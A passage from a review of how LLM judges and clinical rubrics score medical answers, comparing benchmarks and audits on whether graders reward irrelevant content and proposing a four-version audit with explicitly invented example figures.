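| 10 | 33.3% | 4.8% |
| 15 | 50.0% | 28.6% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

The threshold comes from doctors' answers to 285 of the cases. These answers met 10.19 criteria on average, but the median was 9, so at least half of them would score zero. Either the answers were inadequate or the criteria require more than doctors consider necessary. The second explanation would be a serious problem for a test of focus.

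The 11 models tested met 60.2% of the generic criteria, such as those on disclaimers and communication, but only 38.8% of those specific to the case. The threshold is meant to address this imbalance. However, only about 1% of the answers that reached the threshold met no case-specific criteria, so the shortcut it blocks is rare. The threshold also left the ranking of the models unchanged.

Above the threshold, each further criterion adds 4.8 points, compared with 3.3 under plain scoring, so breadth raises the score more. The criteria bank that doctors consulted when writing rubrics includes an item against "redundant, off-topic, or repetitive content". Where a rubric includes that item, an answer that violates it loses one criterion, so a digression that meets two others still raises the score. Zheng and colleagues found only a weak relationship between length and score (a correlation of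 0.21 after controlling for the model and the case), but length is a poor measure of how much of an answer is irrelevant. They acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect how serious an error is.

### GAPS: items derived from a guideline

*GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) penalises irrelevant content directly. An AI agent searches a clinical guideline and the research it cites, drafts an answer to each question and extracts the scoring items. The positive items are must-have, should-have or nice-to-have points. The negative items range from harmless mistakes to dangerous advice, and dangerous advice reduces the whole score to zero. The published test set has 92 questions on lung cancer and 1,691 scoring items.

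To penalise irrelevance, a program compares each sentence of the answer with all the positive items and applies a small penalty for each sentence that matches none of them. This avoids the main difficulty with writing absence criteria, which is foreseeing every possible digression.

This rule's weakness is that it grades each sentence by whether it is on the list, and the list may not match what the asker needs. Guidelines are written for all patients. The CDC's recommendations on the pill, for example, cover vomiting, diarrhoea and several missed pills. An agent working from them could list all of these as nice-to-have points, and the comprehensive answer would earn credit for including them. With a shorter list, the answer would lose marks for those sentences, but an answer would also lose marks for a necessary caution that the agent had failed to list.

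Chen and colleagues report that the automated grading agreed with five senior clinicians 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Those figures cover the 1,691 items, which don't include the irrelevance rule, so it is unclear how often clinicians would agree that a sentence it flagged was irrelevant.

### Telling the judge who is asking and why

Unlike a fixed list, a judge could adapt to the asker if it had enough information about them. One of DeLucia and colleagues' prompts states that the user is not a health professional and may be a patient, a caregiver or a member of the public. Their judges still sometimes required more clinical depth than a patient needs. The information that the asker is a layperson may help a judge assess an answer's vocabulary, but it doesn't show whether this person needs advice about diarrhoea.

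The judge in *EHRNote-ChatQA* has much more information, because it receives all of the patient's discharge summaries as the authoritative source of facts. It is instructed to use the question to determine what is essential, which protects a focused answer, but it isn't told to deduct points for surplus details.

For the missed pill, a useful description would include the facts that make the extra advice unnecessary, such as that the person has missed no other pills recently and isn't ill. The judge could then check whether each sentence would change what this person should do or help them do it safely. This seems the most promising remedy, but neither study measures its effect separately. To do that, a researcher would have to run the same judge with and without the description.

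### Sentence-level and whole-answer ratings

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation framework formerly called LongQAEval, measured a drawback of checking relevance sentence by sentence. The study used 100 questions from K-QA, each answered by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, for a total of 300 question-answer pairs. Six physicians rated the answers, three per pair, on whether they were correct, addressed the specific question and communicated risks. They rated each answer once as a whole and once by sentence, with up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer.

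The table shows how well the physicians agreed with one another, measured by kappa. The first sentence-level figure measures agreement on ratings of individual sentences, and the second measures agreement on the answer-level verdicts derived from those ratings.

| | Whole answer | By sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

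Sentence-level rating suits correctness because a rater can usually check a claim on its own. Relevance depends on the question and the rest of the answer, so raters agreed on it far more when they considered the whole answer. Ratings of risk communication were unreliable with either method, probably because raters have to decide what an answer should have said.

Nearly all the sentences were correct, which may partly explain the high agreement on correctness. This version of kappa assumes that raters who guess would use every option equally often, so it stays high when almost everything gets the same rating.

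The average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, suggest that finer ratings reduce the effect of length.

| Answers by | Average tokens | Correctness, whole answer | Correctness, by sentence | Relevance, whole answer | Relevance, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 106 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 124 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 170 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

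The physicians' short texts received the lowest ratings for correctness when rated as whole answers, but the highest when rated by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suggest that raters had confused length and elaboration with correctness. Ratings for communicating risks changed in a similar way. They rose with length for whole answers, from 0.03 for physicians to 0.20 for GPT-4 and 0.38 for Llama, but were around 0.3 for all three when rated by sentence.

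Another possible explanation is that raters who see the whole answer lower its correctness score when it leaves out something important, which is hard to notice in any single sentence. Sentence-level rating might therefore remove a length bias, hide real omissions, or do both. The answers differed in author and style as well as length, so the result suggests that finer ratings help but does not prove it.

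The relevance ratings are more surprising, because the shortest answers scored lowest with both methods. An answer can meet the criterion even if parts of it don't address the question, and in the combined verdicts a single relevant sentence was enough. Even so, the relevance score for Llama's long answers fell by 0.20 when physicians rated them by sentence, while the score for the physicians' own answers fell by only 0.06. This may be because longer answers contain more sentences that don't address the question.

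Rating six sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for the whole answer, but rating only three gave similar results in about half the time. The researchers also tested GPT-4o as a judge. On a three-point scale, the sentence-level instructions improved its agreement with the physicians on correctness but reduced it on relevance, as they did for agreement among the physicians. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians on both criteria about as much as they agreed with one another. The study covers only primary care, and the researchers hired the physicians on a freelance platform, where they had limited ability to verify credentials.

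The results support rating correctness for each sentence and relevance for the whole answer. A judge that checks each sentence for unnecessary material should therefore see the full answer and the asker's situation every time.

### The audit of judging formats

Format and prompt also affect how well a judge recognises surplus text. In their audit of German hospital documents, Pakull and colleagues tested three formats: a score for each criterion, a choice between two texts, and a pass-or-fail check for errors. They ran the judges with the plain criteria, with the written rules used to train the human raters, and with worked examples, and they also tested a jury of three models.

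Written rules made the scores less accurate for all six judges, while worked examples made them more accurate for three. When the judges chose between two texts, examples improved all six, though only two significantly. When they checked for errors, examples raised the share of errors found by 17 percentage points for one judge and lowered it by 15 for another. No prompt improved any judge in all three formats.

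Writing a careful definition of "relevant" may not correct the bias. Pakull and colleagues suspect that written rules override a model's existing understanding of words like "succinct", while examples refine it. But Genovese and colleagues describe a project in which written guidelines reduced a GPT-4o judge's error more than examples did, so teams need to test their own prompts. Succinctness scores were especially hard to improve through prompting. On summaries of clinical reports, they were off by 1.05 to 1.40 points on a five-point scale, whichever judge and prompt were used.

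The other formats also had problems. When judges chose between two discharge summaries, 17% to 34% of their verdicts changed with the order of the summaries. Their agreement with the experts on which summary was more complete ranged from −0.06 to 0.39, compared with 0.51 among the experts. The judge that caught the largest share of serious errors, 90%, also raised many false alarms.

The audit can't establish which format is best, because each was used on different documents. The pass-or-fail check also didn't cover irrelevant content. It might work well for this, since *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites a study in which replacing graded ratings with yes-or-no questions raised agreement among evaluators by 0.45 on average. The review recommends correcting such figures for chance.

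### When a jury of judges helps

Some teams replace a single judge with several and take the majority verdict. Suppose each of three judges is right with probability p. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are (p³) or exactly two are (3p²(1 − p)), which adds up to:

> majority accuracy = 3p² − 2p³

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading advice from three language models, found a result close to the second case. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas independent errors would have given 64.9%.

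A standard formula converts the average correlation r between the errors of n judges into a number of independent votes:

> effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a test outside medicine, the correlation between judges was 0.39, which made nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate their shared errors. Using several copies of the same model helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), going from one copy of a small model to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

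Using a jury of rubric judges has also not clearly helped. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the median score of several judges with the best single judge on seven sets of ratings, and the median was not clearly better on any. The jury in the audit by Pakull and colleagues brought no clear gain either.

A jury can reduce random errors, but not a preference that most of its members share. Four of the five judges in Rwanda were too lenient on irrelevant content, so a majority vote among them would probably be too lenient as well. To build a better jury, a team would test judges on the same answers and combine those that make different errors, even if they come from the same company.

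### A proposed audit with four versions of each answer

None of these designs includes a direct test of whether a judge distinguishes needed from unneeded content. The audit proposed below combines the methods above with the expansion and truncation pairs described earlier. No team has yet run it in this form.

For each question, a clinician writes a core answer that deliberately leaves out one point the asker needs, then three longer versions of equal length. For the missed pill, they could be:

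| Version | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Take the missed pill now, even if that means two in one day, and carry on with the pack. | 19 |
| Core, reworded at greater length | Take the pill that you missed as soon as you have read this, even if that means you end up taking two pills in the same day, and carry on taking the rest of the pack. | 36 |
| Core plus unneeded content | The core, followed by: If diarrhoea lasts 48 hours, use condoms until you've been well, and taking pills, for seven days. | 36 |
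| Core plus needed content | The core, followed by: You don't need any extra contraception, such as condoms, because you have missed only one pill recently. | 36 |

At least two other clinicians, each given a description of the asker, then check the versions independently. They check whether the rewording adds nothing, whether the unneeded content is true under the local guideline, and whether the asker needs one addition and not the other. A British team, for example, would have to change the threshold in the diarrhoea sentence. If the clinicians disagree, the team leaves the question out of the main analysis and reports how often this happened.

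The judge scores all four versions separately, in random order and several times each. So does a second group of clinicians, who don't know which version is which. Subtracting the core version's score from each of the others shows how much added length, unneeded content and needed content each change the score. If the team uses a checklist, someone has to write it before seeing the versions.

Suppose the team does this for 100 questions, with scores from 0 to 100, and tries three prompts. All the numbers are invented.

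| Who scored | Core | Length premium | Unneeded-content premium | Needed-content premium | Needed minus unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | −2 | −3 | +20 | 23 |
| Judge, plain prompt | 70 | +2 | +9 | +12 | 3 |
| Judge told to reward brevity | 70 | −6 | −8 | +2 | 10 |
| Judge told the asker's situation | 68 | 0 | −1 | +16 | 17 |

With the plain prompt, the judge gives unneeded content three-quarters of the credit it gives needed content. Of the 9 points for unneeded content, about 2 are due to length and 7 to the content itself. An expansion test would show little bias, because the judge hardly rewards length.

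A length penalty can't widen the gap between the premiums for needed and unneeded content, because the three longer versions have the same number of words and would lose the same number of points. A penalty large enough to remove the 9-point premium for unneeded content would also cut the premium for needed content from 12 points to 3, leaving the same 3-point difference.

The brevity prompt removes the reward for unneeded content, but mostly by lowering the judge's scores for additions in general, so the judge now gives almost no credit for advice the asker needs. A team that looked only at the unneeded-content premium might miss this. Describing the asker's situation works better here, because the judge then separates needed from unneeded additions almost as much as the clinicians do.

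The team would also need to check whether the differences could be due to chance. If a premium typically varies by 20 points from question to question, its average over 100 questions has a margin of error of about plus or minus 4 points. That would rule out zero for the plain judge's unneeded-content premium of 9, but not for its length premium of 2. The team would need to calculate a separate margin of error for the difference between the needed and unneeded premiums.

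The judge's score might also depend on a sentence's wording rather than its relevance. To rule that out, the team can keep the answers the same and change the question. If the person adds that they have had diarrhoea for the past two days, the sentence about diarrhoea becomes necessary. If including that sentence raises the score by the same amount in both cases, the judge's scoring doesn't account for the asker's situation.
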